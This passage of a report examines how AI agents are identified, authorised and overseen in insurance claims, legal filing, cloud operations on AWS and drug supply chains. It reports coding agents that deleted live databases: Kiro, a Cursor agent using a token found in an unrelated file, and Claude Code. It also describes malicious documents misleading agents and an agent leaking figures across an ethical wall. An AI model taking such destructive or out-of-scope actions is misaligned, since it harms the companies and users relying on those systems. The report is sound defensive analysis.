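The difference between reporting a claim and settling it matters most to the driver, because accepting a settlement for an injury usually ends the right to ask for more. It may also matter to the company that makes the driver's agent. Most states license public adjusters, who negotiate property claims for policyholders for a fee, and negotiating someone else's injury claim can count as practising law. The company takes on much less legal risk if its agent only uploads photographs than if it argues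 about the amount.

Glover wants the reinsurer's agent to verify that the insurer's agent acted within its delegated authority before accepting liability. The insurer would then have to reveal its internal approvals in a form the reinsurer's software can process. Reinsurers now rely mainly on their contracts and a right to inspect the insurer's files. Since the two companies already know each other well, a contract that makes the insurer responsible for its agent's decisions might be enough.

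Glover also argues that current systems treat authentication as authorization, because they check whether a system may connect but not whether a particular action is appropriate. This criticism is fair for a claims platform that treats every connected garage alike, but less so for OAuth, whose rich authorization requests could set a maximum price for one repair if insurers and garages agreed on the fields. Glover lists the lack of common messaging and vocabulary among the main barriers, along with old systems and fragmented data.

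Insurers already decide some simple claims automatically, and Glover reports that partnerships between insurers and logistics companies have produced signed proofs of insurance that outsiders can check instantly. Glover forecasts that major European insurers will begin research and development in 2027 and have end-to-end claims automation in production by 2032, but doesn't name any insurer that has committed to those dates. The industry's record with shared infrastructure is a reason for caution, since B3i, its best-known blockchain consortium, became insolvent in 2022.

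### What supervisors already ask for

American regulators have so far focused more on how insurers govern AI than on how an agent identifies itself. The model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023 "carries no authority" of its own, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. States issue their own versions, including the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) and a Mississippi bulletin from July 2026. The model bulletin calls for insurers to have a written programme for managing their AI, including systems they buy, and to show examiners how the programme works.

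In March 2026, twelve states began testing questions for those examiners to ask insurers. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers, includes the August draft of the questions, which the group hoped to finish by its autumn meeting. Under the draft, an insurer would report how many generative or agentic models it uses in each part of its business, including claims and prior authorization. For high-risk models, it would give the name, version, developer and date of the last test. It would also explain how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether the system's actions can be reversed.

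The draft has no questions about which credentials an agent uses, which systems it can open or who owns it. An insurer that ran a claims agent and a payment agent on the same model might report a single model, even though the claims agent only reads files and the payment agent sends money.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, suggested more specific evidence at the group's August meeting. According to the NAIC minutes, an insurer with an agentic system should be able to show that it has tested the agent's permissions, that it can reconstruct what happened from its logs, and that someone can override or stop the agent and return the process to a safe state. Looking up information should need less approval than changing a customer's coverage or issuing a payment. Imsirovic said identity, delegated authority and revocation might become core governance questions.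 His presentation was for discussion only and didn't change how AM Best rates insurers.

Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov contrasted two failures to show why their consequences matter. Staff can correct a chatbot that gives a customer false information, but an insurer might never recover from an agent that deleted its claims data to free up storage space. A record naming the agent would do little to help the insurer in the second case, because preventing the loss would have required denying the agent permission to delete the data.

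Another NAIC group has proposed a framework for outside suppliers of data and predictive models used to price and underwrite property and casualty insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The law firm Alston & Bird says that the proposed registry isn't meant to be a licensing system, and that insurers would still have to check their vendors. A software vendor's claims agent seems to fall outside this framework, and a garage's own agent certainly does.

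Connecticut has proposed a requirement much closer to access control, under which insurers would need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). To do this, an insurer would first have to decide which actions each agent is authorized to take. California is at an earlier stage. Its insurance department is asking insurers how they use and govern AI and what role vendors play. Replies are due on 30 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

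New York's Part 500 requires insurers and other financial companies to limit each user's access to sensitive data to what the user's job requires. It also restricts privileged accounts, which are user or service accounts that can change security settings or other accounts. An insurer can apply these rules to an AI agent that has its own account, but the insurer has to write down what the agent's job is. "Claims" would be too broad for an agent that only needs to read repair estimates. The multi-factor authentication requirement refers to individuals, so it gives little guidance on how an agent should log in.

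The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion in August 2025 on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Most claims handling is in this group, because the Act's high-risk category for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. EIOPA expects record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity in proportion to the risk, and holds insurers responsible for systems they buy. The opinion doesn't create a separate identity or licence for an agent.

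### The insurer's own agents and everyone else's

Most agents that insurers have deployed seem to be internal and fairly modest. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August that agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots. Most deployments he had seen were in lower-stakes roles, such as answering common questions or helping with research. In claims, AI usually summarised files for adjusters. On governance, he most often heard that a human was in the loop, but he had seen little documentation. AM Best does not formally collect this information, so his account is an informed impression.

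Agents could soon do more, judging by research from the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, cited by Imsirovic, on the agent tools that developers are building. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65% in 16 months, and the number of servers able to execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover developers in general and don't show how many insurers let an agent pay a claim.

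Existing access controls work reasonably well for an insurer's own agent. The insurer hosts the agent's identity, chooses its permissions, can name a licensed adjuster as its owner and can switch it off. A payment cap at the gateway can also limit the damage if a malicious invoice misleads the agent. The insurer may have neglected these controls, but it can put them in place without anyone else's cooperation.

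A supplier's agent is harder to control. The insurer can restrict what the garage's agent does in the claims system, but it can't inspect the agent's model or see who else at the garage uses the same key. The contract can require a separate credential, notice of important changes and a contact who can stop the agent. A large repair chain might agree to these terms, but a garage with three mechanics probably depends on whatever its software vendor offers.

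The driver's agent is the hardest case, because the insurer has no say in which assistant its customers choose and may not recognise one that uses the driver's password. It would be better for the insurer to offer a separate connection that lets customers' agents report a claim, upload photographs and check progress, but requires the driver to log in personally to accept a settlement. OAuth can already enforce those limits. The insurer would still have to make the connection convenient enough that drivers didn't give their agents their passwords instead.

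## Legal services: whose identity covers an agent's filings and signatures?

An insurer can ask a driver to log in personally before accepting a settlement, as evidence of who agreed. In American federal courts, a lawyer's login is also part of the lawyer's signature on every document filed through the court's website, and by signing, the lawyer makes a personal promise about the contents. An AI agent that files with the same login makes that promise in the lawyer's name.

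### What a court login certifies

Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which CustomsMobile reproduces, treats an electronic filing as a person's signature when three things are true:

- the filing came through that person's e-filing account
- that person authorised it
- that person's name is on the signature block.

The federal rules for criminal cases and appeals contain nearly the same sentence, as the copies on CustomsMobile and Counsel Stack show.

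Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion, unless the party has no lawyer and signs personally. The signer certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the filing has no improper purpose, its legal arguments have a proper basis, and evidence supports its factual claims or probably will. If the certification is false, the judge can punish the signer and usually the signer's firm.

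Courts control who gets electronic filing accounts. In the Eastern District of Texas, the clerk registers lawyers admitted to practise there, who must protect their passwords and report any compromise immediately. Under the Northern District of California's *Local Rule 5-1*, the login is equivalent to "a permanent, individual electronic signature". So the login also connects each filing to the lawyer's licence, which few of the credentials in healthcare or insurance do.

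### An agent files a motion

Suppose Northside hires a law firm to sue the insurer over unpaid scans in federal court in San Francisco. An agent at the firm drafts a motion, logs in as the lawyer and files it. The court's system then emails a notice to everyone in the case. According to *File a Case*, a guide from the federal judiciary's online service, PACER, the notice contains the docket entry, an electronic stamp, the recipients and a link to the document. None of this would show whether the lawyer, a paralegal or an agent had filed the motion. Under the local rule, the motion counts as filed once the system sends the notice, so the firm can't withdraw it unnoticed.

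An agent that files with a lawyer's login is impersonating the lawyer, but the courts permit a version of this. A lawyer in the Northern District of California may authorise "another person" to file with the lawyer's login and "retains full responsibility" for the result. The Court of Federal Claims' *RCFC Appendix E* limits use of a login to the lawyer's "authorized agent". Both rules suit a paralegal, but it is unclear whether either covers software. The person using the login also only submits the document and does not sign it. The Northern District of California explains on its page about signatures that the signature must belong to the lawyer or the litigant, not to an assistant or agent.

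The legal result depends on what the lawyer did before the agent filed:

| What the lawyer did | Is it the lawyer's signature? | What follows under Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the final motion and approved it | Yes | The lawyer has certified it and answers for how well they checked it |
| Told the agent to file whatever was due | Probably, because Rule 5 doesn't say how specific the authorization must be | The lawyer has certified a document without any inquiry and risks sanctions |
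| Never allowed the agent to file, but left the password where the agent could find it | No, though the court will presume that it is | If the lawyer rebuts the presumption, the motion is unsigned, and the court must strike it unless someone promptly corrects this |

The second row is probably the most dangerous for a busy firm, because a general instruction may be enough to create a signature but can't replace the inquiry the lawyer promises by signing. Rule 5 doesn't require a record of the authorization. The firm could create one by having the lawyer approve a digest of the final file, as ChainIT proposes for payments. It would then give the login to a small program that files only the matching document.

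When a document has several signatories, the Northern District of California requires the filer to attest that the others agreed to the filing, and to keep evidence of their agreement until a year after the case ends. An agent could easily add the standard attestation to a joint motion without anyone having asked the other side's lawyer.

Courts already punish lawyers for AI errors under existing rules. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

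Licensing rules for lawyers don't restrict people who represent themselves. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing for himself in his own case after he allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. The court needed a separate order because disbarment had ended only his right to represent others.

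### What bar associations have added for agents

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the usual starting point in the United States. It applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and supervision, to generative AI, and deals mainly with lawyers who prompt a tool and check its answer. States have since extended this approach to agents. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2026) says that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. The Alabama guidance also covers emerging agentic tools, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

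Oregon lawyers may use AI agents to talk to prospective clients, with qualifications, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The lawyer must monitor the agent so that it doesn't appear to take on a client, promise services the firm can't deliver or guarantee a result. The opinion applies the rule on supervising non-lawyers to the company that provides the agent, not to the agent itself. That works when a firm buys an agent but gives less guidance to a firm that builds its own.

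California's rules are the most specific. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which addresses agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court, tells lawyers not to let AI systems file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make representations for them. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court. The agent in San Francisco could therefore prepare the motion, and perhaps upload it after approval, but the lawyer couldn't let it decide that the motion was ready to file.

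The State Bar of California avoids Oregon's difficulty by treating supervision of "technological agents" as part of a lawyer's own duty of competence. It also expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates can change it.

### One agent, several clients

Lawyers must keep a client's information confidential, sometimes even from colleagues. Suppose a lawyer who used to represent the insurer joins Northside's law firm. The firm puts up an ethical wall, which keeps her away from the case against her former client. Its document system enforces the wall by blocking her account from opening Northside's files.

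The firm then gives the whole office a research agent that has its own account and access to every matter. The new lawyer asks it what insurers usually pay to settle disputes over scans. The agent searches everything it can read, finds Northside's confidential settlement limit and includes the figure in its answer. The document system followed its rules, because it checked the agent's account and not hers. She never opened a forbidden file, so the log shows no breach of the wall.

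The obvious repair is for the agent to read only what the person asking may read. But this doesn't protect clients who share a lawyer. If Northside's lawyer also represents a dental practice, that lawyer may open both clients' files, and an agent drafting the dentist's settlement letter could borrow Northside's figure. The firm needs to include the matter in the scope as well:

files the agent may read = agent's files ∩ user's files ∩ current matter's files.

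The third set needs to come from the firm's records rather than the model, which a malicious document could mislead. The same limit has to apply to the agent's memory. If the agent read Northside's files on Monday and saved a note, checking its file access on Tuesday won't stop it from using the note for the dentist. Running a separate copy of the agent for each matter, each with its own memory, would be safer. Some work crosses matters, such as checking whether a new client conflicts with an old one, but an agent can do most of that from a list of names without opening the files.

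Formal Opinion 512 warned about a simpler form of this leak, in which a tool learns from one client's information and reveals it to lawyers working for another client, even within the same firm. The State Bar of California is more concerned with agents that have continuous access to email, calendars and client files. It tells lawyers to limit that access and not to let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. It leaves the technical design to each firm.

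### Contracts, signatures and practising law

An agent's legal powers involve three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, Northside's agent might order knee braces by exchanging messages with a supplier's agent.

**Software can generally form a contract for its principal.** The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no individual reviewed their actions or the terms, as the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains. The federal E-SIGN Act also allows such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

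UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that countries can adopt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also limits the supplier's right to rely on an action if Northside couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that. Northside might therefore have a defence if the agent ordered 40,000 braces for a clinic with three doctors.

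**Does an agent's signature have legal effect?** Under UETA and E-SIGN, a signature can be any electronic symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. "Person" includes a company, so the agent's key can produce Northside's signature if Northside intended to sign that way, but the software itself isn't the signatory. E-SIGN excludes pleadings and briefs, so court rules still apply to those.

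An agent that orders braces isn't practising law. If it told the supplier's owner whether a warranty clause would survive a lawsuit, that might be legal advice, which states restrict to licensed lawyers. A valid contract and signature wouldn't remove that licensing requirement.

### Garfield.Law

England and Wales have gone furthest in admitting AI to legal practice, but they did so by licensing a firm rather than the AI itself. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, whose AI assistant helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The assistant handles claims of up to £10,000, and the firm had about 15 people at launch, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

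Before approving Garfield, the SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, because language models too often invent it, and it takes each step only after the client approves it. Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services* reports that Garfield says it doesn't advise on the merits of a case. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

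The SRA stressed that Garfield "is not autonomous", so the approval gives little indication of how the regulator would treat an agent that files on its own initiative. The company holds the approval, and the SRA's announcement mentions closer oversight of early claims and continued monitoring, but not a new approval when the model changes.

The High Court's ruling in *Mazur* then raised doubts about who was conducting Garfield's cases. English law allows only authorised people to conduct litigation, with a few exceptions such as people representing themselves. RPC's *Legal practices* explains that the judge ruled that unauthorised employees may support a solicitor but may not conduct litigation themselves, even under supervision. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, received permission to appeal.

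Garfield's founder, Philip Young, said the ruling didn't affect the firm. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he argues that software isn't a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so can't conduct litigation. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that one of Garfield's solicitors is conducting it. The High Court looked at the substance of what people did, so a solicitor who never examined a case might struggle to claim they ran it. The appeal concerned human staff, so it may not settle the question for software.

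Garfield has since won its first reported court victory, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, and Young claims it is the first anywhere for an AI-powered firm. One win is little evidence of how well the system works across many claims. Supervision has also become stricter. Slaughter and May report that judges in *Munir* warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to be reported to the SRA. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) describes a warning notice in which the SRA holds solicitors accountable for the output of generative AI and expects firms to have controls in place before using it.

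### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched a protocol in June 2026 for recording the terms that agents agree to. It developed the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) with the technology company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google and IBM. A seller puts a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms. It can then add more evidence in four levels:

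| Level | What it adds | What the supplier could show after selling Northside the braces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a known address | Northside's agent could have read the terms |
| 2 | A hash of the terms, tied to the transaction | Which version applied |
| 3 | The buyer's signature over that hash, with a timestamp | Northside's key accepted that version |
| 4 | The chosen law, the method for resolving disputes and contact details | Where and how the parties agreed to settle a dispute |

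The second level takes little extra work and helps settle disputes over what the terms were. If the supplier later adds a restocking fee to its terms, Northside can recalculate the hash from its saved copy and show that the fee wasn't there when it ordered. Both sides have to keep the document, because nobody can recover the text from a hash.

Consent is harder to prove. At Level 1, Legal Context Protocol describes going ahead with a purchase after finding the terms as "affirmative consent", but its Appendix E acknowledges that no binding authority has decided whether an agent's purchase at this level binds its principal. The appendix also overstates what the third level proves when it argues that a buyer who signed can't later deny consent. A thief with the agent's key could produce the same signature, and so could the agent itself after reading a malicious product description. The appendix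 overstates the effect of advanced electronic signatures under EU law as well. It gives them "presumptive legal effect", while eIDAS treats only the stricter qualified signature as equivalent to a handwritten one.

LCP also can't establish that Northside allowed the agent to buy anything. A "Buyer Policy" can record the agent's limits, but the supplier still needs a reason to trust that Northside wrote the policy. The protocol leaves this to other systems, such as x401, which lets a service request proof of who authorised an agent (Biometric Update, *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*). Even a complete technical chain may not be enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can't show whether someone validly granted the legal authority behind a permission.

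The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that LCP doesn't make an agreement enforceable or block a bad transaction. It supplies evidence for a later dispute, and consumer law can still override the terms. The association also has a commercial interest in such disputes because it earns fees from arbitration. Agentic Trust in Depth's earlier draft, *Agent Legal Context*, includes an example that names the association's arbitration rules and a web address belonging to Integra Ledger. Sellers can choose another forum, but many may copy the example, and a buyer's agent might accept private arbitration without anyone at the clinic considering it. Northside could prevent this with a gateway rule that holds any purchase whose terms require arbitration until a person has read them.

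## Cloud operations: whose permissions should an agent use on live systems?

A rule that holds purchases with arbitration terms is easy to write because Northside knows what it wants to stop. Rules for an agent that repairs live computer systems are harder to write because nobody knows in advance what will break or what the repair will require.

Suppose Northside's patients book appointments on a website that a software company runs on AWS for several hundred clinics. The company has an operations agent that investigates faults and sometimes fixes them. One Monday morning, the site stops accepting bookings.

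### One repair, three roles

On AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can assume for a limited time. When the agent asks to assume a role, AWS checks whether it may and, if so, returns temporary credentials, which might last an hour.

The agent starts in a role that lets it do little except write logs and assume other roles. It assumes a second, read-only role to look for the fault, and finds that the database has run out of disk space. It proposes adding storage, and an engineer approves. The agent then assumes a third role to make the change.

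Three further limits apply to that third role. A session policy narrows the role for one task. A permission boundary, which the security team attaches to the role, sets the most that the role can ever grant. The company can also set limits for a whole AWS account. For permissions that come from the role, the agent may do only what all four allow:

role's permissions ∩ session policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ account limits.

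The role might cover every database the company has, while the session policy allows changes only to this one. If the boundary excludes deleting databases, the agent can't delete any, even if somebody later adds that permission to the role by mistake. AWS notes that a session policy can restrict a role's permissions but never expand them. This is scope attenuation, which the platform can enforce here because it holds all four sets of rules.

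AWS permissions can be too broad to limit an agent to one kind of repair. The same permission, ModifyDBInstance, covers adding storage to a database, changing the administrator's password and switching off the setting that protects the database from deletion. An agent allowed to add storage can usually do the other two as well. A company could put a small program between the agent and AWS that only adds storage, but it would need another program for each new kind of fault.

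Some repairs take place inside the database, where AWS roles don't apply. To delete a corrupted table, the agent needs a database login, and the database's own permissions determine which tables it can access. AWS's central log, CloudTrail, records calls to AWS but not the commands the agent runs inside the database, so the company has to log those separately.

### The engineer's permissions or the agent's own

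The company could avoid most of this work by letting the agent use an engineer's permissions or a shared service account:

| | Engineer's permissions | Shared service account | Separate agent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything the engineer can | Everything that any program using the account needs | Only what the company grants for this work |
| What the log shows | Usually just the engineer | Just the account | The agent's role and session, and the engineer if the software adds a name |
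| What happens if the company cuts off access | The engineer may be locked out too | Other programs stop | Only the agent stops |

A separate role for the agent is best for both least privilege and the audit record, provided the company doesn't share it among several agents. The software that assumes the role supplies the session's name and labels, including the engineer's name, so an auditor has to trust that nobody has altered that software.

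Coding assistants that run on an engineer's computer often use the engineer's permissions. AWS warns that companies give engineers broad permissions because they rely on human judgment as a safeguard, and agents lack that judgment.

AWS offers a compromise for agents that reach its services through MCP servers run by AWS. According to AWS, these servers label each request, so a company can let an engineer delete files but block the engineer's agent from doing the same. The caller can't forge the label. The log can also show that the request came through an MCP server, but only if the company has turned on more detailed logging.

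An agent that can run its own commands may bypass the MCP server and call AWS directly with the engineer's credentials. The request then has no label, so the rule against deletion doesn't apply. A separate role without permission to delete files prevents deletion by either route.

### Why a good technical fit still fails

Existing standards fit cloud operations better than healthcare, insurance, law or trade between companies. The software company administers the agent, its roles, the database and the log, so no outsider has to interpret the company's scopes or trust its record of who approved a change. AWS already issues short-lived credentials and records their use in one place. Adding storage to a database also doesn't require a state licence.

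Deciding what the role should permit is difficult. Restarting a server, replacing a damaged database and deleting old files are ordinary repairs, but each can also cause an outage. A role that excluded them all would be safe but not very useful. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and leave the question open.

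AWS has had the same problem with its own operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent. In December 2025 AWS advised customers to give it only read permissions. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), published in June, allowed the agent to make changes, but only through individually listed actions. By August AWS had replaced the list with permission for every action outside nine identity and account services, and for a few lookups within them. The agent therefore can't give itself new permissions, but the policy would let it delete any database in the account. AWS probably found that it couldn't list every action a repair might need.

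Other controls limit what the agent can do with this policy. According to Classmethod's hands-on test, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an operator must approve every change, and the agent then works under a session policy that covers only the approved operations. The software also rejected an unsupported operation that would have opened a firewall port. But the role itself permits almost anything, including a deletion that a tired operator approves by mistake, so safety depends mainly on the approval.

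### Three agents that damaged live systems

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the Financial Times cited four people who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

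Kiro was using an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the operator, and that the engineer didn't need the second person's approval that the company would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customers had inquired about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

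The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the agent chose the deletion and the role allowed it. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage whether a person or an agent was using it. Its comparison with other tools is weaker, because AWS itself advises in its security guidance that permissions suited to a person may be unsafe for an agent.

Reports of a second outage are harder to assess. The Financial Times said the outage involved another Amazon agent, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said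 only one of them involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

**PocketOS and Railway.** In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database in nine seconds with one request, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

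The agent used PocketOS's own API token for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, as writing that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. NIST warns about this danger from forgotten credentials.

Railway largely accepts this version of events. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the difference clear.

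Nobody approved the deletion, and Railway's API didn't require approval. Users had 48 hours to undo a database deletion made on Railway's website, but they couldn't undo one made through the API. Railway recovered the data from its own systems.

**DataTalks.Club.** On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS when the agent destroyed the database of a different project, an online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, explains how this happened.

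Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. He stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current list with one that included the course platform. The agent then ran the command that deletes everything on the list.

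Grigorev doesn't specify whose credentials the agent used, but they were broad enough to delete the network, the servers, the database and its automatic backups. Nobody manually checked and approved what Terraform was about to delete. The agent said it would use the command because this was "cleaner and simpler", and Grigorev let it continue because the explanation sounded logical. AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

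Authentication and revocation would have done little to help in these cases. AWS and Railway both received valid requests, and the damage was done before anyone could have revoked a credential, as with the theft of Drift's tokens. Companies rarely publish such accounts, so these cases can't show how often agents damage live systems.

### Making deletion slow

Railway responded by announcing in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API would also take 48 hours to become permanent. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, stored backups where Terraform couldn't delete them, and began testing those backups every night. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

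With a delay, nobody has to predict what the agent will do. The agent can keep broad permissions because the company has time to reverse its mistakes. But the website still stops working until someone restores the data, and a delay doesn't help if the agent has sent patients' details to a stranger. An agent with enough permissions may also be able to remove the delay first, so the company should give permission to remove it only to a role the agent can't assume.

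Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent ignored the tools Railway had designed for agents and called the API directly with a token it found on the computer.

### What regulated customers ask for

The software company running the booking site also has to satisfy its customers' auditors. A federal hospital would require approval under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. If clinics take card payments on the site, PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, applies. Northside might ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls. A European insurer that books medical examinations on the site has to comply with DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience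 in finance.

The access rules in these texts don't have a separate category for AI agents, so auditors have to apply rules written for users, system accounts and suppliers:

| Rules | What the text requires | What an auditor can ask about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, using NIST's SP 800-53 controls | Tie each user's identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users", and give those processes least privilege | For whom did the agent act, and where does the log show it? |
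| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirements 7.2.5 and 8.6 | Limit system accounts to the access they need, review it periodically and restrict people's use of them | Why does the agent need each permission, and who can give it instructions? |
| SOC 2, criteria CC6 and CC8.1 | Control access, and authorize, test and approve changes | Who approved these changes, and what proves it? |
| DORA and its technical standards | Record, test and approve changes, and keep approval independent of the people who request and make them | Could the person who requested the change also approve it? |

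FedRAMP's wording fits agents well, because an agent repairing a database for an engineer is a process acting on a user's behalf. Giving the agent a separate role therefore isn't enough if the log leaves out the engineer. For systems whose failure would do the most harm, the NIST controls also require irrefutable evidence of who performed certain actions. That evidence would be hard to provide if the agent ran under the engineer's own login.

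PCI DSS is harder to apply because it treats people and system accounts differently. It allows a person to log in to a system account only in exceptional circumstances, with management's approval and a record of who did what. An agent with its own role looks like a system account, but an engineer who can tell it to do anything has much the same power as someone logged in to that account, without logging in. A careful company would record each instruction and who gave it. PCI DSS also forbids storing passwords in scripts and settings files, but only for system accounts that a person could log in to, so an API token like PocketOS's might fall outside the rule.

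Under SOC 2, a company chooses most of its own controls. An accountant then checks whether they were suitable and, in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over a period of months. If the company promises that a second engineer approves every change to live systems, the accountant will pick some changes and ask for the approvals. A ticket that the agent marked "approved" proves little, because the agent could have written it. An approval made under the second engineer's own login, with the exact command attached, is much better evidence. The company also needs a complete list of the agent's changes, or the accountant can't tell whether unapproved changes are missing from the sample.

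DORA's rule on independent approval is directly relevant to the Kiro outage. An EU bank that let one engineer start an agent and accept its changes without a second person's approval would probably break the rule, even if the role had exactly the right permissions. Review by the agent itself, or by another agent under the same engineer's control, wouldn't make the approval independent.

The European insurer also remains responsible for its compliance when an outside company runs the technology. If the booking site supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the insurer rights of access, inspection and audit. The software company can show the insurer its agent's roles, approvals and logs. If another vendor runs the model, the software company may have less to show about it, so it would need matching rights in its own contract with that vendor.

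## Supply chains: how do companies and customs authorities recognise each other's agents?

A software company can negotiate inspection rights with its vendor because they have a contract, but companies in a supply chain often have to answer requests from companies they have never dealt with. No single organisation issues everyone's credentials, sets everyone's permissions or keeps the log.

Suppose a drug company in Ireland makes a blood pressure medicine and ships it to the United States. A wholesaler there buys it and sells some to the pharmacy next door to Northside. Each company uses AI agents for the paperwork, and the recipient learns different things at each step:

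| Step | Do the two sides know each other? | How the recipient recognises the company | What the recipient learns about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's agent orders from the wholesaler | Yes | The wholesaler's own checks when it opened the account | Whatever the contract requires |
| Customs broker's agent files the import documents | Yes | The broker's licence | Probably nothing |
| Pharmacy's agent asks the manufacturer to verify a pack | Often not | A signed credential or a manual check | Usually nothing |
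| Ingredient supplier's agent shares data on where an ingredient came from | Sometimes | A credential for the company | No agreed format yet |

### Verifying a pack of medicine

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) lets companies trade prescription medicines only with "authorized" partners. A manufacturer needs a valid registration with the FDA, while a wholesaler or pharmacy needs a valid licence, usually from a state.

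For ordinary sales, the buyer and seller can check this once, when they start doing business. The check is harder when a pharmacist suspects that a pack is counterfeit. The pharmacy's agent can ask the manufacturer to verify the serial number, but the pharmacy bought the pack from a wholesaler and may have no relationship with the manufacturer. Slides from an industry pilot, published by the FDA, suggest that traditional checks on a new partner might take days, while a networked check should take less than a second.

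The industry's answer is the authorised trading partner credential, a verifiable credential that a company keeps in a digital wallet. Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *Foundational Blueprint for 2023 Interoperability* (2026) explains how it works:

1. An approved issuer checks that the pharmacy is the organisation it claims to be and gives it an identity credential.
2. The issuer checks the pharmacy's licence and adds a second credential confirming its authorised status.
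3. The pharmacy lets its verification service, a company that routes these requests, use its wallet.
4. For each request, the service asks the wallet for a signed, short-lived copy of the credential and attaches it to the message.
5. The manufacturer's wallet checks both signatures, the dates and whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

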